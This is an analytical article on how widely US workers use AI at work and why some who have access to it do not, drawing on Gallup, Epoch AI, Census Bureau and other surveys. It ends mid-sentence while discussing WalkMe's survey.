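Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, worked with the polling company Ipsos on two surveys whose results cover narrower groups. In March 2026, half of US adults had used AI in the past week, and of the employed people among them, half used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. If employed adults use AI about as much as adults in general, roughly a quarter of workers used it that way. The share who use AI at work at all could be higher, because this estimate leaves out people who use it more for personal tasks.

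The second survey, in July, asked 1,106 employed adults about ten tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports AI use for each task only among people who do it. AI use was 57% for designing computer systems or software, 46% for analyzing data and 25% for maintaining records. Reporting use this way avoids a problem with workforce-wide figures, which count people as non-users even if their jobs involve nothing that AI does well. But even among people who design software, more than four in ten did not use AI for it.

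### Counting firms instead of workers

The Census Bureau's surveys of businesses show lower AI adoption than Gallup's surveys of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026), the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. In Gallup's surveys from those months, about 40% of employees said their organization had integrated AI.

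The two results are compatible because most firms are small and large firms are more likely to use AI. A hypothetical economy might have 90 firms of 10 people and 10 firms of 500. If 12 of the small firms and 6 of the large ones use AI, then 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 3,120 of the 5,900 workers, or 53%. Employees can also use AI at a firm whose managers would tell the Census Bureau that it uses none.

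The business survey also has a break in its series, because the Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025. Comparing 2026 with early 2025 would therefore mix real growth with the effect of the new method. Allen reports that the adoption rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the change.

### Behind what?

Semafor's April article said that adoption "still lags" without naming a standard. The answer changes with the comparison.

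Generative AI has spread at work at least as fast as the personal computer did. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that the two had spread equally fast there, counting from the first mass-market product in each case. Once they included use at home, generative AI had spread faster than either the PC or the internet. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, says that in the version of their study published in January 2026, they found that generative AI had spread faster at work than the PC.

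The comparison with PCs somewhat favors AI, because an employer had to buy a PC and put it on someone's desk, whereas a worker can open a free chatbot on a machine that is already there. A count of users also doesn't measure how much they use the technology. In late 2024, when 23% of employed respondents had used generative AI for work in the previous week, it assisted with only 1% to 5% of all work hours. The evidence therefore supports claims about how quickly people have started using AI at work, but not about how quickly work has changed.

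Employees' use could also be compared with what executives expected, but no published forecast gives the share of employees they thought would be using AI by now. The available forecasts cover the share of firms using AI. Between 20% and 23% of businesses in the Census Bureau's survey expected to use AI within six months, only about three points more than already did. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that senior executives in seven countries, surveyed between May and July 2026, expect only a net 4% of firms to move from using no AI to using some over the next three years. Employees' use is hardly late compared with these modest forecasts.

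Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told WCBM that the rollout was fast by historical standards, but that its pace might disappoint in a "narrative environment that has been saturated in big claims". Much of the talk of lagging adoption probably comes from comparing the rollout with these much bolder claims. The gap is a fair reason to criticize the claims, but it doesn't mean that workers are slow to adopt AI.

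Under the financial executives' plans for 2026, the median large firm's subscription budget would cover full-price Copilot seats for at most 39% of its staff. Frequent use by 32% of the workforce does not look low for that level of spending. The comparison is crude, since many people use free tools and some firms spend far more. A company that has bought a seat for everyone and finds half of them unused has a real problem, but national averages can't show how many companies are in that position.

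The case that use trails employers' rollouts is strongest when rollout is measured by access to AI. About half of the employees whose organizations make AI available are not frequent users. Epoch AI found that 76% of employed AI users with an employer-paid subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. This looks like a smaller lag, but Epoch AI asked only people who had used AI in the past week, which excluded employees who leave their subscription idle and use no other AI.

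Frequent use is also more than a year behind organizational adoption. It was at 32% in August 2026, while adoption was already at 37% a year earlier. At the past year's pace of nine points, frequent use would take almost two years to reach the current 49% for adoption. It may never get there, because an organization can integrate AI into one department, or into a system that most of its staff never touch, and every employee who knows about it will still count toward the 49%.

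## Who uses AI often and who does not

Even where employers provide AI tools, frequent use depends heavily on rank. In Kemp's February 2026 figures, managers and project managers fall between leaders and individual contributors. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* gives the trend by level for the whole workforce, including people without access. Kemp gives the figures for late 2025.

| Share who are frequent users | 2023, all employees | Q4 2025, all employees | Q2 2026, all employees | February 2026, where AI is available |
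| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | 17% | 44% | 51% | 67% |
| Managers | 15% | 30% | 36% | 52% |
| Project managers | – | – | – | 50% |
| Individual contributors | 9% | 23% | 26% | 46% |

Across the whole workforce, the gap in frequent AI use between leaders and individual contributors grew from 8 points in 2023 to 25 points in the second quarter of 2026. Because frequent use roughly tripled in both groups, the ratio between them barely changed. Leaders were 1.9 times as likely as individual contributors to be frequent users in 2023 and 2.0 times as likely in 2026. The ratio between leaders and managers changed more, as managers went from 2 points behind leaders to 15 points behind over the same period.

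Part of the gap between leaders and individual contributors comes from access. If nobody without access is a frequent user, and access hardly changed between late 2025 and February, then 66% of leaders (44/67) and 50% of individual contributors (23/46) had access to AI. If individual contributors had the leaders' level of access and kept their own rate of use, 30% of them would be frequent users instead of 23%, and the gap would shrink from 21 points to 14. So access might account for about a third of the gap, and different rates of use among people with access for the rest.

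Most frequent users are probably still individual contributors, because there are so many of them. Overall, 30% of employees used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026. If the rate among everyone above individual contributors was between the managers' 36% and the leaders' 51%, then individual contributors make up at least 60% of the workforce and at least about half of its frequent users.

### Industry, occupation and desk work

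In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, according to Gallup, as did 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries Gallup tracks, the share was between 8% and 17%. Daily use in technology had risen 13 points from 31% in the last quarter of 2025, while daily use among all employees had risen 4 points.

An industry contains many kinds of work, though. A software company has receptionists and a hospital has accountants. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, breaks Gallup's data down by occupation as well. Makridis, an economist at Gallup and Arizona State University, used answers from 33,743 employees aged 20 to 65, surveyed between 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. These are approximate shares for that last quarter:

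| Occupation | Frequent users | Infrequent users | Non-users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing and mathematics | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| Business and finance | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Science, arts and media, education, law | 28–35% | 26–31% | roughly 35–45% |
| Personal care, transport | under 15% | under 10% | over 75% |

Frequent use also rises with household income, but mainly at the top. The rate was about 19% in households earning under $48,000, about 20% in those earning $48,000 to $90,000, and nearly 46% in those earning $180,000 or more. In 2023, it was between 8% and 11% in most income groups. With other characteristics held constant, an employee 20 years older was only about 4 percentage points less likely to be a frequent user, while an employee with a college degree was 9 to 16 points more likely to be one than an employee without a degree.

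Kemp attributes the difference between roles mainly to desk work. Leaders and managers spend more of their time writing, planning, analyzing and communicating, which chatbots handle well. Gallup's closest measure of desk work is whether a job is "remote-capable", meaning someone could reasonably do it from home, even if they don't. In the last quarter of 2025, 40% of employees in remote-capable jobs were frequent users, compared with 17% in other jobs. In 2023 the figures were 13% and 8%.

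Desk work can't explain the whole gap between leaders and individual contributors. If it were all that mattered, frequent use among leaders would be at most 40%, even if every leader had a remote-capable job, but it was 44%. It may be more realistic to assume that 70% of leaders and 35% of individual contributors have such jobs, though these shares are invented. Desk work would then account for 0.35 × 23, or about 8 points, of the 21-point gap that quarter. Its true contribution could be larger, because being remote-capable is only a rough measure of whether a job involves the kind of work AI helps with. The effect of desk work also overlaps with that of access, since employers presumably buy AI licenses for desk workers first.

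### What an exposure index measures

Economists have a finer measure of how well AI suits a job, the exposure index. Kemp mentions such indices as a reason why some people with access don't use AI. The most widely used is by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), and Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, describe how it works. It starts from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, then put each task into one of three classes:

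- A task is directly exposed (E1) if GPT-4 alone could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality.
- It is exposed with additional software (E2) if GPT-4 could save that much time only in combination with other tools.
- Otherwise it is not exposed.

The score for an occupation is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2,

where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks in the first two classes. If an occupation had 20 tasks, 6 of them directly exposed and 8 exposed with additional software, its score would be 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50. Bloom and Makridis report averages of about 0.43 to 0.47 for the employees they studied.

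The index measures how much of a job AI could speed up, not whether the employer allows AI or the worker wants it. It is also dated, because today's systems can do many things that GPT-4 could not.

Workers in occupations more exposed to AI are more likely to use it, and Makridis finds that frequent use has grown faster in these occupations since 2023, most clearly where AI could replace existing tasks. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that exposure scores explain "some, but far from all" of the variation in use across occupations and tasks. In most occupations, fewer than half of the workers use generative AI for their job. An exposure index can't explain why some workers in an occupation use it and others don't, since they all get the same score.

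In Bloom and Makridis's analysis of 34,749 survey answers from 2024 and 2025, the date of the survey explained 2% of the variance in who used AI frequently. Adding broad occupation groups raised this to 7%, and adding industry and personal characteristics as well raised it to 11%.

That looks tiny, but the variance explained is a misleading guide for a yes-or-no outcome. The split by remote-capable jobs shows why. Gallup's averages imply that about 40% of employees have such jobs. The share of variance that the split explains is then

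(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.23²) / (0.26 × 0.74) ≈ 0.07.

The two job groups differ by 23 percentage points in frequent AI use, with one group more than twice as likely to be frequent users as the other, but this difference explains only 7% of the variance. Job type can strongly affect group averages and still be a poor predictor of whether a particular person uses AI.

Some gaps between groups disappear after accounting for people's backgrounds and jobs. Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to be frequent users over the two years, but the gap shrank to 0.8 points when Bloom and Makridis compared people with similar education and other personal characteristics. When they also accounted for occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points *less* likely to be frequent users. The gap between leaders and individual contributors probably wouldn't disappear in the same way, because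 much of it remains after a generous allowance for desk work, but a similar analysis by role could test this.

### The people in between

Kemp counts people who rarely use AI among the holdouts. Whether they belong there matters because about a fifth of all employees are infrequent users. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month. Gallup's August figures were 32% for frequent use and 53% for total use. Together, these results suggest that most infrequent users use AI a few times a month and a minority only a few times a year. The split is approximate because the two surveys cover somewhat different workers.

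Many people also move between the groups. Gallup surveys the same panel repeatedly, so Makridis could compare 46,067 pairs of consecutive answers, each pair from one person.

| Answer in one survey | Non-user in the next | Infrequent user in the next | Frequent user in the next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-user | 75.4% | 16.2% | 8.4% |
| Infrequent user | 17.5% | 54.6% | 27.9% |
| Frequent user | 7.1% | 15.5% | 77.3% |

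Of the people Gallup surveyed more than once, 42.9% changed group at least once. Infrequent users were the most likely to change, and those who did were more likely to increase their use than to reduce it. Some of this movement is probably noise. Gallup defines AI for respondents as any case of a computer doing or enhancing a task that people normally do. That definition is so broad that someone could answer differently in May and August without having changed their habits.

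Makridis concludes that frequent use has grown since 2024 mainly because infrequent users began using AI more often, with new adopters contributing less. The table supports this only in part, because there are far more non-users than infrequent users. In late 2025, roughly 55% of the workforce were non-users, 20% were infrequent users and 25% were frequent users. At the rates in the table, 5.6% of all employees would move from infrequent to frequent use by the next survey, and 4.6% would move directly from non-use to frequent use. Some of the second group must have passed through infrequent use between surveys, since Gallup asked about AI only once a year before mid-2025. About one in four non-users had become users by the next survey.

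Frequent users do not necessarily like AI. In Makridis's data, people who think they may lose their job to technology are more likely to be frequent users. Where the employer had not communicated a clear AI strategy, frequent users reported slightly more burnout than non-users (0.115 standard deviations, about a move from the 50th to the 55th percentile) and slightly lower job satisfaction. These are correlations, and demanding jobs may lead to both burnout and frequent AI use.

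*AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the polling company Ipsos for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, similarly reports that two-thirds of workers expect AI to make work worse overall, through lost jobs and greater pressure. The share is about the same at all levels of education, yet 80% of college graduates use AI at work at least occasionally. If two-thirds of graduates expect AI to make work worse, at least 46% of graduates must both expect this and use AI at work, which is more than half of the graduates who use it. Graduates are more hopeful about their own jobs, which 46% think AI will improve.

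### What frequent users use it for

In the second quarter of 2026, frequent users were more likely than infrequent users to use AI for every kind of task Gallup asked about. In percentage points, Kemp found some of the largest differences in everyday uses such as writing, email and general problem-solving. The relative differences were largest for more specialized work:

| Share of AI users who use it for | Frequent users | Infrequent users |
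| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding assistance | 22% | 8% |
| Automating processes | 21% | 8% |
| Managing tasks, schedules or projects | 21% | 9% |

Kemp thinks frequent users have found uses more clearly connected to a specific part of their job. That is plausible, but there are two more mundane explanations. Programmers have more reason than most people to use AI every day, so they make up more of the frequent users. And people who open a chatbot four times a year have had few chances to try it on many kinds of work. The table doesn't show that teaching infrequent users to automate things would turn them into frequent users. Nearly four in five frequent users don't use AI for coding, so most of them use it for more ordinary work.

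### Better jobs

Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) reports that 52% of employees who use AI at least weekly have "quality jobs", compared with 32% of those who never use it. The study surveyed more than 17,000 workers. Its data are from early 2026, according to *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) by Jobs for the Future, which leads the research. The study rates jobs on five dimensions: finances, workplace culture and safety, opportunities for growth, voice in decisions, and the structure of the work. A quality job must meet minimum standards on at least three of these, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Landmark study shows less than half of U.S. workers have a quality job* (2025), which describes the first edition.

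*AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), published with Gallup's AI results in October, describes AI users as more likely to "already hold quality jobs". "Already" implies that the good job came first, which is plausible because the desk jobs that suit AI also tend to pay better. However, the 20-point difference compares different people at one time, so it can't show which came first. The difference is also partly due to how a quality job is defined. One of the five dimensions includes influence over how the employer introduces technology, and people with that influence are more likely to end up with tools they want to use. The study interviewed over 11,000 people in both 2025 and 2026. Comparing those who took up AI between the two interviews with those who didn't would be a much better test of whether AI use improves a job.

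The published figures do allow a rough estimate for the people in between. Chalfant gives the share of employees who use AI at least weekly as 28% and the share who haven't used it at work as 54%, which leaves 18% who use it less than weekly. Overall, 41% of workers have quality jobs. If *x* is the share among the less-than-weekly users, then

0.28 × 52% + 0.54 × 32% + 0.18 × *x* = 41%,

which gives about 51% for *x*. Rounding could move this by several points either way, and the 41% includes some workers who aren't employees. But people who use AI only now and then seem to have jobs about as good as those of weekly users, and much better than those of people who never use it. On this measure, grouping them with the holdouts looks wrong.

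### Fewer layoffs

James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* compared employed people with people unemployed because of a layoff in the first quarter of 2026. The shares of infrequent users were calculated by subtraction.

| Use of AI | Laid-off workers | Employed workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-users (once a year or less) | 62% | 50% |
| Infrequent users | 16% | 22% |
| Frequent users | 22% | 28% |

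Based on these shares, non-users were about 1.6 times as likely as users to be in the laid-off group. The difference was larger in technology, where those who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it at least monthly. James and Pendell found that the overall pattern held after they accounted for age, education, type of industry and time since the layoff. They conclude that workers who use AI at least monthly "appear more insulated from layoffs".

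The evidence for this is weak, mainly because of timing. A fifth of the laid-off workers had lost their jobs more than a year earlier, and most of the others had lost theirs during the previous year, while AI use was rising fast. In Gallup's surveys, non-users made up 60% of all employees in the second quarter of 2025 and 55% that August. If the laid-off workers were describing their last job, a group that was typical when they left would include roughly 55% to 60% non-users, which would account for most of the gap between 50% and 62%. Adjusting for time since the layoff should help, but this is hard to do well when the comparison group has never been laid off.

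The sample also includes only people who were still out of work. Someone who lost a job in October and found another by January counts as employed. If AI users find new jobs faster, perhaps because they have more education or work in occupations with more openings, they would be underrepresented in the sample even if employers laid them off at the same rate as everyone else.

In the table, infrequent AI users are under-represented among laid-off workers by at least as much as frequent users are. If using AI protected people from layoffs, one would expect frequent users to be more under-represented. The sample may be too small to support a conclusion, since only 6% of the unemployed adults Gallup asked gave a layoff as the reason. The threefold difference in technology is based on even fewer people, because only 13% of the laid-off workers came from that industry.

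James and Pendell acknowledge that differences in skills or type of role could explain the gap. Type of role seems more likely to matter, because they adjusted for industry but not for occupation. A technology company that cuts its support staff and keeps its programmers would produce this pattern even if its managers never looked at who uses AI. Only 1% of the laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason they lost their job, though employers don't always explain their reasons, and some of the restructuring that workers cited may have involved AI.

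## Why workers with access to AI do not use it

In February 2026, Gallup asked employees whose organizations make AI available why they didn't use it or used it infrequently. Kemp published four of the reasons for both groups, and O'Brien and Sanders reported two more for non-users.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% | 10 points |
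| Concerned about data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 points |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 18 points |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 points |
| Have used AI at work and do not find it helpful | about 25% | – | – |
| Do not feel prepared to use AI effectively | about 20% | – | – |

The percentages of non-users who gave each of these six reasons add up to about 216, so respondents could give more than one, and the average non-user gave about two. An employer that addresses one reason will often find that the same person has another.

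The overlap also matters for Semafor's "nearly half", which combined ethics and privacy. The share who gave at least one of these two reasons is

43% + 43% − the share who gave both.

The share who cited ethical opposition, privacy concerns or both could be anywhere from 43%, if the same people gave both reasons, to 86%, if nobody gave both. If the two reasons were unrelated, it would be about 68% (1 − 0.57 × 0.57). People who have one worry probably tend to have the other, which would lower the figure, but it would fall to 49% only if 37 of every 43 ethical objectors also cited privacy. Jones's "nearly half" is therefore probably too low for the group Gallup asked.

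At most a third of US employees have AI available to them and do not use it. Of these non-users, 43% are ethically opposed, which is at most 14% of all employees. The true figure is probably below 10%, because the one-third limit also counts infrequent users.

### Which reasons set non-users apart

A reason can be common among non-users without explaining why they don't use AI. Privacy is the clearest example, because infrequent users cite it almost as often, with a difference of only 5 points. If each group had 2,000 respondents, that difference would barely exceed its margin of error. The differences for ethics and usefulness are much larger, and Kemp concludes that these two reasons distinguish people who never use AI from those who use it occasionally.

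That conclusion holds up reasonably well. Non-users cited every reason more often than infrequent users did, averaging 1.7 of the first four compared with 1.2, so some difference on each item is expected. But they were 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely to cite ethics or usefulness, compared with 1.3 times for preferring their current way of working and 1.1 times for privacy.

Ethical opposition doesn't always stop workers from using AI. A quarter of infrequent users, who use AI a few times a month or a few times a year, say they are ethically opposed to it. If there were as many infrequent users as non-users, more than a third of the ethical objectors in the two groups would be infrequent users.

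Another survey at first seems to contradict Gallup. The polling company SurveyMonkey (2026) and the broadcaster CNBC asked American workers in July 2026 what made them hesitate to use AI:

| Reason for hesitating | Use AI weekly or more | Use AI monthly or less | Never use AI at work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy or security | 37% | 39% | 21–26% |
| Moral or ethical concerns | 26% | 37% | 21–26% |
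| Not accurate or useful | 26% | 34% | 21–26% |
| Environmental concerns | 18% | 27% | 21–26% |

In SurveyMonkey's data, occasional users have the most concerns, and those who never use AI have fewer. This is likely because the last column includes people whose employers offer no AI, many of whom have probably never had to decide whether to use it. If half of the never-users were in that position and raised no concerns, 21–26% of all never-users would be 42–52% of those with access, which is close to Gallup's figures. In both surveys, no single concern dominates among people who don't use AI. SurveyMonkey's groups are fairly small, since the whole sample was 1,686 people, including students, according to CIO Dive.

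Neither survey shows what people mean by the reasons they pick from a list, and answers in their own words are more useful for that. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) questioned 868 scientists who write programs for their research. They asked those who had never tried generative AI for programming, or had tried it and given up, to explain why, and 210 replied. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into themes, counting some under more than one.

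| Theme | Replies | Share of 210 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reliance (wanting to build one's own skills) | 45 | 21% |
| Ethics | 45 | 21% |
| No demand (too little or too simple programming) | 42 | 20% |
| Inefficiency | 41 | 20% |
| Accuracy | 40 | 19% |
| Existing tools are enough | 21 | 10% |
| Unfamiliar with the tools | 19 | 9% |
| Privacy | 10 | 5% |
| Enjoyment of programming | 9 | 4% |

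The sample is far from typical of American workers. It consists of volunteers, nearly all at US universities and many of them graduate students, and covers only programming. The content of their answers is more useful than the percentages.

### Preferring the present way of working

The most common reason in Gallup's data, that workers prefer to keep working as they do now, is also the vaguest. Those who give it may be following a habit, or may have compared the two methods and found the old one better. Some may also give it to avoid explaining a deeper objection.

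Many of the scientists avoided AI by choice rather than habit, because they wanted to understand their own code and thought they wouldn't learn to if an AI model wrote it. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues cite some evidence for this worry. In a randomized experiment, researchers at Anthropic, which sells AI models, found that using an AI assistant impaired programmers' understanding of code and their ability to debug it, without saving significant time on average.

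Workers in other jobs have similar concerns. The University of Georgia's *Using AI at work* describes research from Henley Business School in which 42–43% of workers worried about relying on AI too much and 35% feared losing core skills. The research suggests that such workers use AI selectively rather than reject it. Thuy Pisone, the contract administrator, for example, uses AI every week for mundane tasks but told the AP she would rather make her own slides, a skill that took her time to develop.

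Pride may also play a part. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026) reports that pride was the top reason workers gave for limiting their use of AI (39%), ahead of distrust of its accuracy (33%). This is a company's own survey and deserves little weight by itself, but its result is consistent with the scientists' replies.

An employer can address a habit of working without AI, for instance by showing people a faster way to do a task they dislike. Employees who avoid AI to protect a skill are harder to persuade, because telling them how much work it will do for them only confirms their worry. Sometimes there is nothing to fix, because the employee does good work on time without AI and the employer's main loss is the price of the license.

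### Data privacy, security and compliance

Gallup's wording combines at least three concerns. An employee may fear leaking a client's information, fear breaking a rule, or not want the AI company to keep what they type. The wording could also cover worries about data on the employees themselves. Organise (2025), a British platform for workers' campaigns, ran two surveys of 2,000 people each and reports complaints that AI tools secretly monitored performance. People with grievances are probably overrepresented among its respondents, so the surveys show that the concern exists but not how common it is.

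People choose privacy from a list much more often than they bring it up themselves. Among Gallup's non-users, 43% cited it, compared with only 5% of the scientists who explained their non-use. Much academic research involves no confidential data, which accounts for some of the difference. The rest may come from people who agree that privacy is a concern when a survey mentions it but have a different main reason for not using AI. Software engineers fall in between. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), only 38 non-users of generative AI gave their reasons, of whom 13% (about five people) cited security and 10% (about four) cited restrictions set by regulation or their organization.

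Privacy worries don't stop most people who have a use for AI. In SurveyMonkey's data, 37% of people who use AI at least weekly have privacy worries, about the same share as among occasional users. Some workers take considerable risks. WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) surveyed office workers at large organizations in 14 countries. It found that 45% had used AI tools without their employer's approval in the previous 30 days, and 36% reported using such tools with confidential data.

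This is probably the reason on Gallup's list that employers are best placed to address, because they choose the tools and write the rules. But in the July SurveyMonkey poll, 55% of workers said their employer had no official AI policy. In WalkMe's survey, a third of workers didn't know which AI applications their employer allows, and only 21% had ever been warned about AI policies. A cautious employee who doesn't know the rules has good reason not to use AI, even if the employer would have been happy for them to use it.

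Discussing workplace data use may also help. Gallup found later in 2026 that employees who had discussed it trusted their leaders more to handle employee data responsibly. This is only a correlation, and leaders willing to have that conversation may already be more trustworthy. If the law or a client's contract forbids putting data into an AI tool, employees are right not to use it for that work, and reassuring them would be wrong.

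### What ethical objectors object to

Kemp's text doesn't say what the 43% of non-users who are ethically opposed to AI object to. Among the scientists, the most common ethical objections were about the environment (25 of the 45 replies) and the AI industry and how it builds its products (24). One respondent wrote that "the training of AI is basically theft". Others objected to AI companies' conduct, whichever product they were asked about.

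The environment probably matters less to the average worker than to these scientists. SurveyMonkey (2026) asked about environmental and ethical reasons separately in its May 2026 survey and found that 19% of workers had avoided AI over the environment and 28% over moral or ethical concerns. Many of the scientists were graduate students, and among students in the survey both figures were 36%.

*Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) found that 30% of the product managers it surveyed had ethical concerns about using generative AI, including bias they didn't know how to correct, harm to the environment, and the loss of skills, jobs or chances to grow. One feared becoming "a data entry monkey". Yet 72% said that AI improved the quality of their work, so at least 2% held both views, and probably many more did. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative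 AI as a Work Associate* (2025) adds two objections from earlier research, the devaluing of creative work and AI applications' growing use of personal data.

Another objection is that using AI is a form of cheating. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), a study of Americans' moral judgments, found that people's views of an AI application depended on its risks and benefits, but also on whether it seemed dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. In four studies with 1,219 participants in three countries, *A Costly Co-Pilot?* found that people judged someone who completed a task with AI to have a worse moral character than someone who did it unaided. The paper links this to how much effort the person seemed to make. Employees might avoid AI because they think using it is lazy, or because they expect their colleagues to think so.

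Employers can answer such objections more easily if they rest on facts that could change, but *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by de Mello and colleagues, suggests that many people's objections do not. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. Participants' attitudes to four quite different applications also followed a single pattern. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people have a general moral reaction to AI first and form specific arguments later.

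The reaction also predicted behavior. *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post on a later version of the paper, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in moralization predicted a 42% drop in AI use, in some cases 573 days later, on a task where using AI would have benefited the participants. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it measures what people did, although the task was part of an experiment and not their job.

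The blog post goes too far in concluding that people who move between objections are feeling and not thinking. Someone who believes that AI companies stole their training data has no reason to change their mind because the product is useful. One would expect people to hold a moral principle regardless of personal benefit, whether or not they have thought it through.

Some objectors do weigh the benefits. One of the scientists wrote that the environmental and social impacts weren't worth "the small amount of time they would save me". That person might reconsider if AI saved them a day a week. For these objectors, doubts about ethics and usefulness reinforce each other, which may partly explain why these two reasons stand out in Gallup's comparison.

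Employers can respond to a few of the specific concerns by asking vendors about energy use and training data, keeping a person responsible for decisions, and promising not to use AI to cut jobs. They can do little about an employee's opinion of the AI industry. The simplest response may be to let objectors opt out, and most workers seem to want that choice. In SurveyMonkey's May survey, 70% preferred a workplace where AI is optional, 22% preferred it prohibited, and 8% preferred it required.

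### Doubting that AI can help

Some of the 39% of non-users who don't believe AI can assist with their work may be right, because some jobs contain few tasks that current AI can speed up, as the exposure indices suggest. Others may be wrong about their own job, or may have been right a year ago but not now.

About a quarter of non-users have used AI at work and don't find it helpful. Even if all of them are among the 39% who doubt AI's usefulness, more than a third of the doubters (14 points) formed their opinion without an unsuccessful trial at work. They may know their job well enough to be sure, or have tried AI at home. But they are the group most likely to be surprised by a good demonstration.

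The scientists doubted AI's usefulness for several reasons. A fifth had too little programming to do, or programs too simple to need help. Another fifth thought AI took more time than it saved, often because they had to find errors in code they hadn't written. One lost hours because of a command that ChatGPT had made up. A demonstration can't do much for the first group, but a better tool might persuade the second. AI programming tools have improved a great deal since the survey in July and August 2025, so some of those who gave up were judging products that are now well out of date.

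AI's usefulness also varies between tasks within one job. Elizabeth Bloch, a lawyer in Louisiana, told the AP that AI still makes things up when she uses it for legal research, even with tools built for lawyers. But she uses ChatGPT to make her letters and emails more diplomatic. If she had tried AI only for legal research, she might well have stopped using it.

AI can work well enough and still go unused because it is separate from the software workers already use. In WalkMe's survey, 37% of workers said they skip AI because using it would interrupt their work and make them move data between systems by hand. Employers can fix this, though it may take engineering work as well as encouragement.

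Gallup reported that lack of utility was the most common barrier to individual AI use in its late-2025 research. In the February figures, doubt that AI can help ranks fourth. This does not show that workers suddenly became more confident in AI, because Gallup may have asked a different question or surveyed a different group, and the four leading reasons are within 7 points of each other.

Feeling unprepared is the reason that ordinary training addresses most directly, but it is the least common of the published reasons, at about two in ten. The engineering study found a higher figure, with 23% of its 38 non-users citing a lack of skills or time, but that answer also covers people who know how to use AI and are busy. Training could also help with other reasons, for example by showing doubters what AI can do in their jobs. A course that only teaches people how to write prompts would not address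 most of the reasons in Gallup's table.

### Fear of losing one's job

Neither Kemp nor the AP published a figure for fear of being replaced as a reason for non-use. The AP's 18% who thought they were at least somewhat likely to lose their job to technology were a share of all employees. Among those whose organizations had adopted AI, it was 23%. Since 41% of employees reported adoption, the share among everyone else must have been about 15%:

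0.41 × 23% + 0.59 × 15% ≈ 18%.

The evidence suggests that fear is not the main thing keeping workers from using AI. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* reports that frequent users are more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs to technology as people who use AI a few times a month or year. The difference was largest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. These figures count only workers who think the loss of their job is "very likely", who made up 3% to 4% of all workers in most of the surveys.

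In SurveyMonkey's July figures, 10% of people who never use AI at work said AI made their job feel less secure, compared with 22% to 25% of people who use it. Daily users were the only group in which more people said AI made their job feel more secure (27%) than less secure (22%).

This doesn't show that fear has no effect. Non-users more often have jobs that AI can't do, so they have less to fear. Among people in the same occupation, fear could still discourage some from using AI and push others to learn it quickly so they don't fall behind. These effects would partly cancel out in an average. A better test would check whether, among people with the same job and access to AI, those who become more worried then use it less.

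The ethical objections may also include fear of job loss. Workers who feel safe in their own jobs can still object to a technology that may put other people out of work. The product managers named replacement when asked about their ethical concerns. In a March Fox News poll cited by O'Brien and Sanders, about six in ten registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, but about seven in ten employed voters were not very or not at all concerned about their own jobs.

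Workers have nevertheless become more worried. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported in September that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Gallup asked about worry and likelihood in separate questions, so the 18% and the 27% don't form a trend. Total AI use rose 8 points between August 2025 and August 2026, so the growing worry did not stop more people from using AI.

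Employers can't honestly promise that they won't cut jobs, but they can say what they plan to do. Makridis found less fear among frequent users who feel respected and cared for at work. Treating workers this way might make AI less stressful for those who already use it, but the finding is little evidence of whether it would persuade non-users to start.

### WalkMe's survey and the "rebellion"

*White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published by Fortune on 9 April 2026, the same week as Gallup's figures, gave a very different picture of non-use. Its full headline added that 80% "outright refuse adoption mandates", a number that came from WalkMe's survey. WalkMe's press release, *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), reported that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task manually at least once in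 the past 30 days, and that a further 33% hadn't used AI at all.

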